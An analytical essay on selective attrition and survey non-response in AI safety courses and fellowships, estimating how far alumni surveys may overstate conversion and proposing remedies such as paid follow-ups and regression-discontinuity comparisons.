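A course takes an evening a week and several hours of reading, so people who think the subject matters less have less reason to keep attending. For similar reasons, the Finnish data scientist who finished the 2021 Cambridge programme without settling her view had given up on *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, soon after borrowing it in 2019. It was summer, she had other things to do, and the topic did not seem relevant to anything.

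She could honestly have said at the time that she stopped reading because she had other things to do, but she put those things first because she thought the subject unimportant. By 2021 she was helping to run an effective altruism group whose members deferred to her on AI, and she felt she ought to have a considered opinion. She read the same book to the end and came away taking AI risk less seriously.

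Doubtful participants can drop out at a higher rate even if everyone who leaves gives a truthful reason and nobody mentions the arguments. Suppose a work deadline affects half of an intake, regardless of their beliefs. Among those affected, 30% of the concerned participants drop out, compared with 80% of the doubtful ones.

| | Arrive concerned | Arrive doubtful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | 40 | 60 | 100 |
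| Hit by a deadline | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Leave | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Finish | 34 | 36 | 70 |

In this example, all 30 leavers would truthfully blame work, yet concerned participants would make up 49% of finishers, compared with 40% of the intake. If doubters do leave more often, the main reason is probably that they are more likely to drop out when work gets busy, since that doesn't require anyone to quit in protest. The dropouts from ML Safety Scholars who cited other commitments or a heavy workload therefore can't settle whether doubters leave more often.

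Lack of time alone doesn't explain who leaves. In BlueDot Impact's *Alignment participant user interviews*, almost all the participants who reached the end of the taught phase in 2024 already had very full lives, and almost all of them did every required reading. One had arranged with a manager to spend a day a week on the course. Many said they kept going out of commitment to their group or to the staff, whose effort they could see. Commitment to other people may keep participants going as effectively as concern about AI does.

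A lone sceptic may also find the discussions unpleasant. The Finnish participant noticed that she was sorting the readings into "trivially true" and irrelevant, and wished she found them as engaging as others seemed to. In conversations outside the course, she avoided questioning AI safety too much in case she insulted people who cared about it. She felt that they were mostly working out whether she was worth persuading, though she suspected this was partly unfair to them. Her role in her local group gave her a reason to put up with the discomfort. Most doubters on a free online course have no such reason, so some may drop out in the first few weeks.

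But participants can also feel uncomfortable for reasons unrelated to the arguments. In an earlier round of the Yale fellowship, one participant dropped out after another participant was insensitive during an exercise on charitable giving. If an exit form recorded the reason as "didn't feel comfortable in the group", this departure would look the same as that of an isolated sceptic.

First-hand accounts from doubters who left are rare. The clearest comes from someone who quit the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a long forecasting contest in 2022. This forecaster put a lot of thought into the first round of predictions, but lost interest when nobody, themselves included, got a discussion going, and asked the organisers to withdraw them. They remembered the tedium of rewording the same general scepticism about existential risk to fit a series of slightly different questions. A sceptic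 may have only one answer to all such questions, while someone who thinks a risk is real can find new things to say about each. A course that spends weeks on variations of one threat could tire a doubter in the same way.

In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, the former president of Columbia University's effective altruism group explains why he left the movement. He objected to poor standards of reasoning in university groups, to retreats he thought could be manipulative, and to paying student organisers. Because he was an insider, his account is a poor guide to why a newcomer leaves in week two. But it shows that people can leave because of how a group reasons, which a question about the probability of catastrophe would not detect.

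### Why doubters might stay

People also drop out of courses that make no contested claims. According to figures BlueDot cites, online courses in general lose a far larger share of their students than most AI safety programmes do. The Lisbon Data Science Academy's records of a small data science course suggest that many of the students who left had not done the work. Of the 20 who did not graduate, 13 had completed less than half of the expected workload.

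Staff polled the 20 to find out why they had fallen behind, and nine replied. Five of the nine believed they had done more than half the course, though only seven of the 20 had got halfway. So the poll reached mostly people who had nearly finished or people who misjudged how far they had come. An exit survey on an AI safety course would probably have the same bias, with more answers from those who left late than from those who left after the first argument they disliked.

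Unpersuaded participants may leave more often even if courses on other subjects also have high dropout. An AI safety course could retain the same share of its participants as a data science course because its arguments kept some people in and put off about as many others.

Introductory effective altruism fellowships are a closer comparison, because they also ask newcomers to consider unusual and contested conclusions. Their dropout varies widely. A Philippine student group reports in *How we held a successful 1st introductory EA fellowship* that 28 of 36 participants (78%) finished in spring 2021. About $20 of Facebook advertising brought in seven of the finishers, so they were not all friends of the organisers. In one discussion group of an international online fellowship in December 2021, seven people came to the first session and three or four were still coming by week 4. Applying to that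 programme had involved little more than choosing a time slot.

These courses cover similar ideas, so the large gaps between them must come mostly from who got in and how the organisers ran the sessions. Belief could still have a moderate effect within each course, but it would be hard to see in completion rates. End-of-course surveys don't help either. *There will now be EA Virtual Programs every month* (Chua and Abele, 2021), written by the online programme's organisers, gives their usual response rate as 30%. Participants in two earlier rounds rated their likelihood of recommending the programme at 9.15 out of 10, but that figure leaves out most of the people who took part.

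Disagreement can be a reason to stay. The participant who saw that discussion group shrink thought the dullest sessions were those in which everyone took turns agreeing about the reading, and the best covered topics people disagreed on, such as the more speculative threats to humanity. Some of BlueDot's interviewees also enjoyed debating statements with someone who disagreed, and came to sessions to hear other perspectives. In a group where most people agree, a sceptic gets more attention and better arguments than anyone else. That would appeal to some doubters and exhaust others, so it could raise or lower attendance overall.

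Doubt can also set in after the course has ended. One person who finished the Cambridge programme gave the case for AI risk the benefit of the doubt, assuming they didn't yet know enough about AI to judge it. After studying the subject for a long time, they decided the arguments did not hold up. They remembered their group ending with more questions than answers, although some of its members went on to seek work or funding in AI safety. Someone like this would not appear as a sceptical dropout, because they rejected the arguments after the final survey.

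### When the convinced leave first

The people most drawn to the subject may also find an introductory course too slow. *We need alternatives to Intro EA Fellowships* argues that eight weeks of small-group discussion may be a poor way to introduce promising students to effective altruism, and calls for formats that let them "move as quickly as they'd like". Someone convinced in week 2 could reasonably leave to read the advanced material and start applying for jobs.

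Some people are already so committed that a course can't raise their commitment much. Fellows in the three summer research programmes put their chance of spending at least five years on reducing existential risk at about 80% when they arrived, and that estimate had not measurably risen by the end. Those programmes were for people who already had some commitment, but an introductory course will usually admit a few such people too.

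If participants who are already convinced leave, the average concern among finishers will be too low, but the measured change may be too high because the course would have changed those participants least. The Harvard event gives a rough idea of how much the change could be overstated. Attendees who had heard a little about AI risk raised their estimate of catastrophe by an average of 12 points, those with moderate familiarity by 10, and those who had heard a great deal by 3. If a course had the event's mix of attendees and the same effect on each group, the average rise would be 7.5 points. If half of the most familiar group left before the end, the average rise among finishers would be 8.7 points.

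That distortion is small, and people who know the arguments aren't necessarily convinced by them. Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well were no more worried about AI than people who didn't. Well-informed participants don't always get bored, either. One of BlueDot's interviewees had already worked through an older version of the curriculum alone, but stayed on the facilitated course and wished they had started with it.

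### Telling selection from persuasion

Economists have long argued about a similar problem among their own students. If economics students behave more selfishly than other students, the teaching may have changed them, or the subject may have attracted people who already behaved that way. Comparing final-year students can't separate the two explanations. Researchers have to test students before any teaching, to see whether the gap already exists, and then test the same people again, keeping track of those who switch to another subject.

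The Harvard event allows a crude version of that comparison. Kestin and Soares asked attendees whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Of the 89 whose answers they could match, 93% agreed before the talk and 96% afterwards. 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement in a 2023 poll, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

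The audience was already 23 points above the voters before the event, which added three more. Part of the 23 may reflect the years between the polls, when AI improved a great deal, and an audience that starts at 93% can't rise by more than seven points. Even so, by this measure, who chose to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mattered far more than the talk itself.

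This also limits how much selective attrition could matter. About six of the 89 did not agree with the statement beforehand. If only those six had left, agreement would have risen from 93% to 100%, a bias of at most seven points. The same audience was much more divided on a more demanding question, such as the probability of extinction, so dropout could distort the average more there.

### Doubters who argued for months

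The forecasting tournament is the best evidence on what happens when doubters stay. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. It brought together specialists in nuclear, biological and AI risks and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Over several stages, participants estimated the probability of various catastrophes, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another.

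The tournament's organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasion, and participants could also earn money for continuing to take part. One participant who stayed to the end found it tedious at times but said they continued because they had promised to, wanted the world to have more forecasts, and wanted the money. None of these reasons depends on believing that the risks are high, so the tournament gave sceptics reasons to stay that a free course lacks.

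*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports large disagreements among the 169 forecasters in a tournament, and "minimal convergence of beliefs" despite months of argument and millions of words. Course organisers who saw the same result would conclude that their sessions had persuaded almost nobody.

In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again with 22 people, 11 of them sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) treats this project as a test of adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The concerned group, all specialists, put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

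These results suggest that more hours of discussion don't necessarily persuade committed sceptics. Even if every doubter stayed to the end of the course, many would probably still be unpersuaded in the final survey. Organisers calculating worst-case bounds should therefore give more weight to the lower end of the range for leavers known to have been firm sceptics at the start.

But volunteers on a course differ from the tournament's sceptics. The Institute recruited superforecasters for their record of accuracy, regardless of their views on AI, and they came with considered estimates and practice in defending them. Most people who apply for an AI safety course are curious or already worried, and some have never estimated the risk. The tournament also exposed everyone to arguments from both sides, whereas an introductory course mostly presents the case for concern. Both differences should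 make a course more persuasive than the tournament, even if nobody drops out.

Courses have also asked a different question from the forecasting studies, usually whether people became more concerned. A sceptic whose risk estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.2% could truthfully answer yes and count as a conversion, while remaining far closer to the sceptical forecasters than to the concerned ones. High conversion rates on courses therefore conflict less with the persistent disagreement among forecasters than they appear to.

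Forecasters who were strongly worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range estimates of the risk. Facilitators are usually worried too, so they may overestimate how many of their group agree with them. If a participant who had kept quiet about their doubts stopped coming, the facilitator would probably assume they were busy.

The tournament's organisers could also make the missing comparison between doubters who leave and those who stay, by comparing the first AI forecasts of everyone who withdrew with those of everyone who stayed, separately for specialists and superforecasters. Participants made these forecasts before the discussion rounds, and the forecaster who withdrew had completed that stage. If sceptics left more often even with money on offer, they would have even less reason to stay on an unpaid course.

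## How far alumni surveys could overstate conversion

No programme has measured how much more often unpersuaded participants drop out than persuaded ones, but the published figures put an upper limit on how much dropout and survey non-response could have inflated the results. The table uses each programme's own definition of "completed", and its last column gives worst-case bounds for the whole intake. A dash means the organisers published no figure, or too little to calculate one.

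| Programme | Intake | Completed | Answered final survey | Reported result | Range for the intake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, 2021 | 168 | about 120 attended 75% of sessions | 83 | 42% more concerned about AI risk | 21–71% |
| ML Safety Scholars, 2022 | about 104 | 63 | 63 | 70% think AI safety more important | 42–82% |
| BlueDot alignment course, 2022 | 342 | – | – | 36% working on AI safety in 2024 | none needed |
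| Harvard and MIT fellowship, 2022 | about 130 | about 60 still attending late on | 65%, base unclear | Interest in an AI safety career up from 4.7 to 7.4 | – |
| AIS Collab Germany, winter 2023 | 118 applied, nearly all admitted | 30 | about 18 | about 25% plan a related career | 4–89% |
| AIS Collab Germany, summer 2024 | 82 | 38 | about 8 | about 25% plan a related career | 2–93% |
| BlueDot alignment course, June 2024 | – | 50% submitted a project | – | – | – |
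| Center for AI Safety virtual course, 2024 | 240 "participants" | – | – | – | – |
| TARA, 2025 | 21 | 19 | 19 | 79% more motivated to work on AI safety | 71–81% |
| BlueDot courses, current claim | – | – | – | 25% of graduates in "impactful roles" | – |

The reported results measure different things, so the table can't show which programme persuades best. The widths of the ranges can still be compared, because they depend only on how much of the intake is missing. They run from 10 points for TARA to about 90 for the German summer round. BlueDot's 2022 count needs no range because staff looked up everyone they had offered a place.

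BlueDot Impact kept no attendance records for its earliest rounds, so the number of people who dropped out of them will probably remain unknown.

### From worst cases to plausible ones

The extremes of these ranges are hard to believe. The top of the 2021 range is correct only if all 85 people who didn't answer the survey became more concerned about AI risk, and the bottom is correct only if none of them did, even though at least 37 had attended regularly.

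A more realistic assumption is that the course also affected nonrespondents, but less often. Suppose they were half as likely as respondents to become more concerned. About 35 of the 83 respondents did (42%), so about 18 of the 85 nonrespondents would have (21%). The overall rate would then be 53 out of 168, or just over 31%, instead of the reported 42%.

The figure of one half is a guess, but it is close to the earlier middle case for this programme, in which non-respondents were 44% as likely as respondents to become more concerned. The same calculation works for any programme that published both its intake and its survey numbers.

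| Missing people's chance of giving the reported answer, relative to respondents | 2021 programme, more concerned | ML Safety Scholars, more important | Germany, winter 2023, career plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 42% | 70% | 25% |
| Three quarters | 37% | 63% | 20% |
| Half | 31% | 56% | 14% |
| A quarter | 26% | 49% | 9% |
| None | 21% | 42% | 4% |

If a share *s* of the intake is missing, the true rate is half the reported one when missing people are 1 − 1/(2*s*) times as likely as respondents to have changed. This is negative if less than half the intake is missing, so the true rate must then be more than half the reported one, even if no missing person changed. This is the case for ML Safety Scholars. In the 2021 programme, where 51% were missing, the true rate would be half the reported one only if practically none of the missing people had become more concerned.

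With 60% missing, the rate halves if missing people were a sixth as likely to change, and with 85% missing, as in the German winter round, if they were 41% as likely. The threshold never rises above one half. So a survey can report double the true rate only if the missing people were less than half as likely to change as the people who answered, however few answered. (An average change in views can fall further than this, because missing people may have moved in the opposite direction.)

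A gap of that size is quite possible. In the invented course described earlier, leavers are 41% as likely as finishers to be persuaded. That course lost 38% of its intake, so the gap raised the measured rate from the true 40% to 52%. With 85% missing, the same gap would make the measured rate twice the true rate.

In the German winter round, 55 of the 100 missing people were no-shows. If none of them planned an AI safety career and the other 45 were like the respondents, the share with such plans would fall from 25% to 13%, even if no attendee disliked the arguments. Some no-shows surely did have such plans, but those plans can't be attributed to a course they never attended.

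### Beliefs, plans and jobs

The missing people probably differ from respondents more on some measures than on others. The selective attrition hypothesis is about how concerned people are about AI risk, which organisers can learn only by asking, because no public record will show that someone left because the arguments seemed weak.

Surveys of people who finish a course probably overstate career intentions by more than they overstate concern about AI risk. Some people drop out because they doubt the arguments, and others because they accept the arguments but decide the work isn't for them. Both groups would report a low chance of an AI safety career, but only the first would report low concern.

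Participants' predictions about their own careers may also be wrong, but organisers can check them later. The 83 respondents in 2021 put their chance of pursuing an AI safety career at 68% on average. If they were right, about 56 of them would do so, which is a third of the 168 people admitted that year, even if no non-respondents did. BlueDot found 36% of the next year's intake working in the field. If the 2021 intake had a similar rate, then either almost no non-respondents entered the field or the respondents were too optimistic. But the two intakes differed, so the similarity between the figures may be a coincidence. Looking up everyone admitted in 2021 would be a better test.

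Jobs are the easiest outcome to measure without a survey, because LinkedIn profiles, staff pages and publications exist whether or not a person finished the course. Counting jobs this way still leaves the sources of error in BlueDot's 2022 count, which are people who are hard to trace and judgments about which jobs qualify.

Counting jobs doesn't correct for self-selection, a separate bias that is probably largest for career outcomes. People who already plan to work on AI safety are the most likely to apply for a course on it, and many of them would have found a job in the field anyway.

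### People who would have changed anyway

Let *R* be the rate among respondents, *M* the rate among missing people and *C* the share of the intake who would have changed without the course. Then

overstatement = *s*(*R* − *M*) + *C*

The first term is the bias from missing people, which a perfect survey of the whole intake would remove. The second is the change that would have happened without the course, which would remain even if everyone finished and answered. In the 2021 programme, the first term is about 11 points if people who didn't answer were half as likely as those who did to become more concerned. If another 10% of the intake would have grown more concerned over those months anyway, from the news or from friends, the course's own effect would be about 21%, half the reported 42%, and neither bias is implausibly large.

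Nobody knows *C* for any introductory course. The nearest evidence is what participants guess they would have done otherwise. About half of the 18 respondents to the winter survey by AIS Collab Germany (roughly nine people) said they would not have engaged with AI safety without the course, as did about a quarter of the 8 summer respondents (roughly two people). These answers are also about engaging with AI safety, which is much weaker than being convinced by it.

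In 2021, one participant thought they would probably not have taken AI safety seriously without the programme. Another thought they would have read most of the material eventually, and that the programme brought this forward by months or years. A survey that measured only whether views changed would count both participants equally.

The estimated cost per career change depends heavily on whom we count as converted. BlueDot Impact put the cost of the 2022 course at roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total if "student" means everyone offered a place. That comes to about £1,400 for each of the 105 people who entered the field after being admitted. If the course made no difference to the 85 who had already hoped to work on AI safety, the cost is about £7,500 for each of the other 20. If it sped up the 85, as BlueDot believes, the cost is somewhere in between.

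The organisers of that course can't observe what a particular participant would have done without it, but they can estimate what participants would have done on average from similar people who didn't take it. One of them overstated the problem in 2024, writing that participants enrol because the topic already interests them, so organisers will never know which steps they took because of the course.

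### The 2026 audit

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in the programmes audited 17 organisations that train people for the field. None had published a comparison group, whether rejected applicants, matched outsiders or people assigned at random. Two had published the response rates for the surveys behind their results, and two had printed methodological caveats beside their headline figures. None had specified its outcome measures before a round began.

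Most of the 17 are research fellowships or career programmes, whose participants already know the arguments about AI risk. BlueDot is one of the few that mainly teach newcomers. The audit therefore provides little evidence about whether sceptics drop out of introductory courses. But it shows that programmes with far more money per participant, and often a scored admissions process, have not measured *C* either.

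The auditor particularly criticised BlueDot's claim about its graduates' careers. BlueDot Impact's home page still gives the 25% figure without defining an impactful role, stating a denominator or describing its method. The same page advertises grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for people who leave their jobs to move into the field. If BlueDot counts people living on these grants as having impactful roles, part of the 25% comes from its own grantmaking. If the figure comes from an alumni survey, it also has the same problem of missing people as the other surveys.

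MATS, a research fellowship that pairs about 120 fellows a round with experienced mentors, was among the more open programmes and published an alumni survey. The response rate was 46%, and 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. The auditor took this as a sign that MATS may be reporting the effect of selection as the programme's effect, since people willing to do research unpaid are likely to enter the field anyway. The 54% who didn't respond add further uncertainty. If every respondent answered this question, the share of all alumni who would have taken part without a stipend could be anywhere from 14% to 68%.

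The fellowship's own figures support this. MATS reported that 24% of the 63 scholars in its winter 2023–24 round might otherwise have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% might have done so with one. Scholars could pick more than one answer, so between 24% and 37% thought they might have done such research anyway.

A newer MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS describes them as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact. Its analysis cautiously counts a blank answer about funding as no funding, but this does not account for alumni who ignored the survey.

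### How programme leaders replied

A MATS leader replied that the fellowship mainly tries to get strong people into AI safety careers quickly. By that standard, someone who would otherwise have entered the field a year later still counts as a success. In the earlier survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. The auditor answered that this goal makes it easier to compare fellows with rejected applicants, since the time it takes to find a first role is equally visible for both groups.

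He also argued that there may be only a few years before AGI, while the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Mentors volunteer their time and want the best applicants, so he thought a lottery could waste that time. These are reasonable objections to a lottery for MATS, but they have little force against looking up what past applicants went on to do, which doesn't affect who gets a place. They have even less force for an introductory course, where the belief question takes a minute and the answer arrives within weeks.

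He said that a good independent evaluation would need people who understand AI safety strategy, and that grantmakers already struggle to hire them. He would support an independent evaluator for the field, but said MATS could not fund one without a conflict of interest. He suggested that AI Safety Camp commissioned and published an external assessment because its fundraising had largely failed, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to do so.

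Finally, he said that Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never published them, and he expected that it had done the same for its other large grantees. Funders may therefore know more than the public does. Other commenters wanted the evaluations published so that programmes could learn from one another. For now, outsiders can't tell whether the evaluations included a comparison group or counted people who dropped out.

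ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps and was not among the 17 organisations, responded by publishing an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment gave the survey's response rate and tried to extrapolate to people who hadn't answered. ML4Good said it would aim for a comparison group in its next round.

### Remedies for each bias

The simplest remedy is to ask applicants about their beliefs after offers have gone out, when the answer can't affect anyone's place, and to repeat the question in the same words at the end of the course. BlueDot already asks people for their availability at this point, so it would need only one more field on the form. Organisers could then correct for attrition that depends on prior beliefs by weighting the finishers to match the original mix. This wouldn't detect people who left because of how they reacted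 to the course.

An exit poll can narrow the range even if most people ignore it. When someone misses two sessions in a row, the organisers email them the same question, with each possible answer as a link, while they still remember the readings. The question should be about belief, not reasons for leaving, since doubters asked why they left may truthfully blame their workload. If 20 of the 85 silent people in 2021 had clicked an answer, the range would have shrunk from 51 points to 39. But leavers who click may be friendlier than those who don't.

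Paying a random sample of non-responders to answer fixes that, but costs more. The organisers list everyone whose final answer is missing, including finishers who ignored the survey, pick some of them at random, and offer each $50. They then email and phone those few people until nearly all have answered. This is better than sending everybody another reminder, which mostly brings in more keen people.

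In the 2021 programme, a sample of 30 would have cost $1,500. If all 30 answered and seven said they had become more concerned, the estimate would be 23% for the silent group and 0.494 × 42% + 0.506 × 23%, or about 33%, for the whole intake. Sampling error would put the true figure between roughly 26% and 39%, compared with worst-case bounds of 21% and 71%. Each sampled person who never answered would widen the range by about 1.7 points. This method corrects for attrition and survey non-response, but it does not show who would have changed anyway.

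That requires people who didn't take the course. The auditor proposed a comparison of applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff, who should be much alike because scores are noisy. The method, called regression discontinuity, works as follows:

1. Before looking at any data, the organisers fix the outcome and the date, such as working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision.
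2. They get applicants' consent to use their scores, or document another legal basis for doing so.
3. Someone who doesn't know who was admitted looks up what people on both sides of the cutoff are doing.
4. The organisers compare the two groups, counting everyone admitted, including no-shows and dropouts.

Excluding dropouts at the last step would bring back the bias from missing people. The comparison also needs a large sample. If 30% of admitted applicants and 15% of rejected ones ended up in the field, organisers would need about 120 people in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference, and more if they also had to adjust for scores. Most programmes would have to pool their data, though BlueDot may be big enough to run the comparison alone.

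The admissions process can make the method harder to apply. MATS (2026) used five rounds of application data and its alumni survey to review how it chooses fellows, so it already has much of the data it would need. But in its summer 2026 round, only the top 600 or so applicants by score reached the final stage, where mentors ranked them for about 120 places. At most about one in five of those who cleared the score cutoff got in. If the fellowship raised someone's chance of an AI safety job by 30 points, the groups on either side of that cutoff would differ by only about six points. Comparing the last people to get offers with the first on the waiting list would be more informative.

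Another problem, according to an ML4Good staff member, is that the programme mostly exists for its best few participants, and nobody comparable to them gets rejected. The auditor, answering a similar point from another commenter, argued that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both can be right, so the result would apply only to borderline applicants.

To measure beliefs, organisers would also have to persuade rejected applicants to answer a survey, probably by paying them. BlueDot estimates that more than 100 local groups use its curricula, so some of those applicants will take a similar course elsewhere, which would make the organisers' course look less effective than it is.

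Courses that admit nearly everyone, as the German rounds did, have no cutoff to use. They could let a random half of applicants start now and the other half next term, then ask both halves the belief question when the first half finishes. The answers from those still waiting would show how much views had changed without the course.

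## Whether dropout makes the AI safety community's beliefs more uniform

Even if unpersuaded people leave courses more often, the people who finish don't necessarily agree with one another more than the people who enrolled did. Losing doubters raises the average level of concern, but it can narrow or widen the spread of opinion, depending on how many doubters enrolled.

Suppose everyone who starts a course puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at either 5% or 25%, and that 50% of those at 5% finish, compared with 80% of those at 25%. If a share *p* of a group is at 25%, the standard deviation of the group's estimates is 20 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) percentage points, which is largest when the group is evenly split.

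| Entrants at 25% | Finishers at 25% | Average estimate, entrants | Average estimate, finishers | Standard deviation, entrants | Standard deviation, finishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 9.0% | 10.7% | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| 50% | 62% | 15.0% | 17.3% | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| 80% | 86% | 21.0% | 22.3% | 8.0 | 6.8 |

If most entrants are doubters, losing some of them brings the group closer to an even split, so the finishers disagree more than the entrants did. If doubters and convinced people start in equal numbers, the spread of beliefs barely changes. It falls clearly only if the convinced are already a majority. In this example, the spread stays the same if 44% of entrants are convinced. Even in a group that is almost entirely convinced, dropout of this kind can't cut the standard deviation by more than 21%. This is because it cuts the ratio of doubters to convinced people by a factor of 1.6,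 and the standard deviation of a very lopsided group is roughly proportional to the square root of the minority's share.

An introductory course is usually only the first step into the field. Someone may then take a second course, do a fellowship and apply for jobs, and doubters may drop out at each stage. If every stage worked like the first, an evenly split intake would have a standard deviation of 7.9 points after three stages and 5.6 after five. If only one-fifth of the intake were convinced, the standard deviation would rise for three stages, and after five it would be 8.9, still above the initial 8.0.

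The standard deviation can also change little when a whole position disappears. Suppose that, of 100 people, 45 put the risk at 25%, 45 at 5% and ten at 0.1%. If all ten in the last group quit, the standard deviation falls only from 10.5 to 10.0 percentage points, although nobody is left who thinks the risk is negligible.

The change is also easier to notice inside a discussion group than across the whole intake. If a fifth of the intake are doubters and organisers randomly assign people to groups of eight, about 17% of groups start without a doubter. If half the doubters then leave, 43% of groups finish without one. Participants in those groups would hear no sincere objections in the last session and might reasonably conclude that few exist.

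### Selection before the first session

Who enrolls probably affects the uniformity of beliefs much more than who drops out. About 90% of the ML Safety Scholars graduates had already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety, though contact doesn't imply agreement. Dropout could account for part of that figure but not most of it, because 55% of the intake would have had such contact even if none of the 41 dropouts had.

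To compare the two filters, suppose that 10% of the people who could apply to a course put the risk at 25%, the rest put it at 5%, and the first group is ten times as likely to apply. The first group would then make up 53% of applicants. At the rates above, dropout would take about five courses in a row to shift the balance that far.

The applicants in this example are more divided than the population they came from, with a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 6. Entry selection makes a group more uniform only when it raises the convinced share well above half. If the convinced were 100 times as likely to apply as others, they would be 92% of applicants, and the standard deviation would fall to 5.5. At the Harvard event, 93% of the audience already agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority, so that group looks more like this second case, at least on that question.

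### Evaporative cooling

These calculations hold each person's beliefs fixed, so they leave out how a group's conversations change after the doubters leave. The best-known argument about this is an analogy from physics in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* by Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on AI risk. Physicists can cool a cloud of atoms by trapping it behind an energy barrier slightly higher than the atoms' average energy. Only unusually fast atoms escape, and because each takes more than its share of the energy, the remaining cloud gets colder.

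Yudkowsky suggested that a group may lose members in a similar way after a shock to its beliefs. The most sceptical members, who had been restraining the others, leave first. The remaining discussions are between extreme believers and slightly less extreme ones, so the group's idea of a moderate position becomes more extreme. The group can become more fanatical even if no individual reacts to the shock by believing more strongly.

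*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* describes how followers of the novelist Ayn Rand split after learning of her affair with Nathaniel Branden. Many left with Branden, and the institute that kept Rand's name reportedly became more fanatical than the original circle. The paper also describes a transhumanist mailing list where a few members insulted every libertarian until most of the libertarians left or stopped posting, after which the list shifted to the left. The mailing list is more like a course, because members left it because they found it unpleasant, not because they had lost faith in anything. Both examples are anecdotes, and nobody measured beliefs before and after.

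Later research has cast doubt on another of Yudkowsky's examples. *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by three psychologists, describes a small group in Chicago that expected a flood and a rescue by flying saucers in December 1954. In the book, the members keep their belief after the prophecy fails and start recruiting. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, used newly unsealed archives to argue that the group had recruited well before the date, that its leader recanted and that the group soon dissolved. The psychologists had also interfered a good deal with the group, and one of them had posed as a spiritual authority.

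Kelly also reports that researchers who later watched other groups after a failed prophecy mostly saw belief or recruitment decline. He thinks scholars came to believe otherwise partly because groups that survive are easier to study than groups that have disappeared. Course organisers have the same problem when they survey only the people who finish.

Doubters may still leave first, as Yudkowsky suggested, even if the rest usually leave too instead of becoming more convinced. An introductory course also differs because most participants have no prior commitment to defend, and a new intake every few months dilutes any shift in the previous one.

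In a hypothetical group of eight, four people start with an estimate of 5% and four with 25%. If everyone stays and discussion moves each person halfway towards the group's average, the mean remains 15% and the standard deviation falls from 10 points to 5. If two of the people at 5% quit before the discussions start, the remaining six end up with a mean of 18.3% and a standard deviation of 4.7 points. In this example, discussion causes nearly all the narrowing, while the departures mainly raise the group's average.

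It is unclear whether discussion has an effect this strong. Psychologists have often found that groups become more extreme and more confident after talking, even when members have exchanged little information. But forecasters in the existential risk tournament argued for months and hardly converged. A course's one-sided readings and friendly group should encourage convergence, but it lasts only a few weeks.

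If departures shift the centre of a group's beliefs, organisers have a reason to keep a persistent objector. Yudkowsky advised groups to wait well past the point where ejecting someone seems justified, because once the oddest member leaves, the next oddest becomes the oddest. He also thought that a member who disagrees with everything makes milder disagreement less conspicuous, although he admitted that this theory may not have worked well for him in moderating online discussions.

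He also gave a counter-argument. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn held that a science makes real progress only after its practitioners stop trying to make their work accessible to outsiders and take a large body of shared technical knowledge for granted. An AI safety team that reargued the case for catastrophic risk every week would get little research done. One commenter on the post replied that excluding dissenters speeds a group up whether or not it is heading in the right direction.

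### When the case comes in stages

People can also filter themselves out according to whether an argument convinces them, without any group discussion. Suppose an argument has five steps, and each step seems sound to 70% of the people who hear it, independently of their reactions to the others. Anyone who finds a step unconvincing stops listening.

| Step | Hear it | Accept it | Stop listening |
|---|---|---|---|
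| 1 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 2 | 70 | 49 | 21 |
| 3 | 49 | 34 | 15 |
| 4 | 34 | 24 | 10 |
| 5 | 24 | 17 | 7 |

Everyone who stays to the end accepts the whole case. The 83 sceptics are split among five objections, and 70% of the people who heard any given step disagree with those who object to it. Believers would feel very secure, since almost everyone who knows the later arguments agrees with them and each sceptic seems to have made an elementary mistake. But if all 100 people had heard all five steps, only 17 would have accepted the whole case.

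If people leave a course when they reject a step in its argument, everyone who remains will accept the conclusion, whether or not it is true. Out of 100 people who hear a five-step argument, 59 would accept the whole case if each step persuaded 90% of the remaining listeners, and 3 would if each step persuaded half. An outsider therefore can't use the agreement among those who remain to tell a strong case from a weak one. The number who dropped out at each step would help if disagreement were the only reason for leaving. On a real course, so many people leave because of work, illness or inconvenient times that it is hard to tell how many left because they disagreed.

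A weak early step can even protect the later ones from criticism. Senders of advance-fee scam emails may benefit from an implausible opening story, because anyone sharp enough to see through the rest of the scheme never replies. A movement could get the same protection by accident. If one of its first claims is off-putting, or a prominent member is abrasive, many capable critics will give up before they reach the parts they know most about.

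However, if only a few people can follow a difficult argument, a small group whose members agree with each other and that most outsiders ignore might be right. To outsiders, this group would look much the same as one formed by repeated self-selection.

Courses fit this picture only loosely, because unpersuaded people often stay. In 2024, BlueDot's organisers considered it a problem that participants could finish without coming to share the concern about catastrophe, and the ML Safety Scholars had a stipend as a reason to stay. The picture fits reading better, since anyone can stop reading without losing anything.

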